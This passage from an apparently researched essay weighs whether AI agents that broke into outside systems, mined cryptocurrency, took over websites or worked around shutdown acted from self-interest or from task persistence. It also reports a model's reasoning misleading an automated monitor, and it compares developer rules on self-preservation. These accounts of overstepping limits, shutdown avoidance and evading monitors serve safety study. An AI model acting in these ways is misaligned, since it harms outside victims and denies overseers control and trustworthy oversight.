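| Money or computing power the agent obtains | Uses it for the task | Also keeps or extends it for itself |
| The period after the task is finished | Stops | Goes on gathering resources or avoiding shutdown |
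| An offer to hand over to a better system | Accepts | Resists |

The fourth break-in provides evidence on the first row. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to exit the task eight times and turned to other systems only when it couldn't. A system intent on staying in operation would have had little reason to try to exit.

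The other rows are harder to fill in from the published cases. Nobody offered these agents a better successor, and we would need to know where ROME's coins went to fill in the second row. The cases therefore support the task explanation mainly because the agents' acts make sense as steps in a task and investigators found nothing else.

Written reasoning is a weak substitute for such records. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 incident with questions, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was described as private. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when given the reasoning, but about 50% when given the actions alone. OpenAI warns that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, though the evidence comes mostly from tests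 that told them to try.

Experiments that change one belief at a time are more promising. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting beliefs to measure how far a model seeks reward. Researchers could adapt this to survival by training one copy of a model to believe that success at a task leads to its replacement, and another to believe that success keeps it in service. If only the task matters to the model, both copies should work equally hard.

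Even if the task explanation is right, it isn't entirely reassuring. An agent that works around a broken form or a paywall may also work around an off switch, as some models did in the laboratory shutdown tests. That would be instrumental self-interest, which can do the same damage as final self-interest until someone gives the agent a reason to stop.

### What nobody has counted

The published cases can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. In August it found a seventh such run in records that the first review had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records from a much wider range of work and found the known incidents again, but no others as severe. Those searches looked for signs of internet access, so they could have missed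 an agent that extended its own run or kept spare computing power inside the company's network.

Other developers have not published comparable totals for all their runs. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Such reports are rare because uneventful tests seldom seem worth announcing.

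Developers also have considerable freedom to decide which cases become public. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. US officials now require AI companies to notify anyone affected by a security incident involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This rule would not make a developer disclose a self-protective act that affected only the developer, because there would be no outside victim to notify.

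### What developers tell their models about self-interest

Developers' rules for how their models should behave differ on whether a model may have interests at all. OpenAI takes the stricter approach. The late-2025 version of its Model Spec forbids its models from adopting self-preservation, shutdown avoidance or resource accumulation as ends in themselves, which means that w in the replacement test should be zero.

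That prohibition covers final self-interest. OpenAI deals with much of the instrumental kind through a separate rule on autonomy. A model working independently must keep to an agreed scope, which can include limits on spending and time. It should avoid acquiring new resources or capabilities, or creating other agents, without prior permission. Mining cryptocurrency, as ROME did, would break this rule even if the agent meant to spend all the proceeds on its task.

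Anthropic allows for self-interest in Claude but ranks it below other goals. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company accepts that Claude may have interests of its own and invites it to think afresh about what death or continuity would mean for an entity like itself. But it ranks human oversight above Claude's other values during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to being shut down or retrained, but it may not resist through deception, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere, and it may not seek power in unauthorised ways.

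Anthropic also promises to preserve the weights of models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that this promise would matter more to a model that identifies with its weights than to one that identifies with its running process.

Each approach has a weakness. If training leaves a model with some attachment to survival, a flat prohibition may teach the model to deny the attachment without removing it. Letting a model state its interests openly gives developers a better chance of noticing them, but telling it that it might have interests gives it more material for imitating self-interest. The ranking then has to hold whenever those interests conflict with oversight.

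Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

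The draft also requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement addresses the persistence behind most of the disclosed violations more directly than a ban on self-interest does, because a model with no interest in its own survival could still do what Mythos 5 did to get its package onto PyPI.
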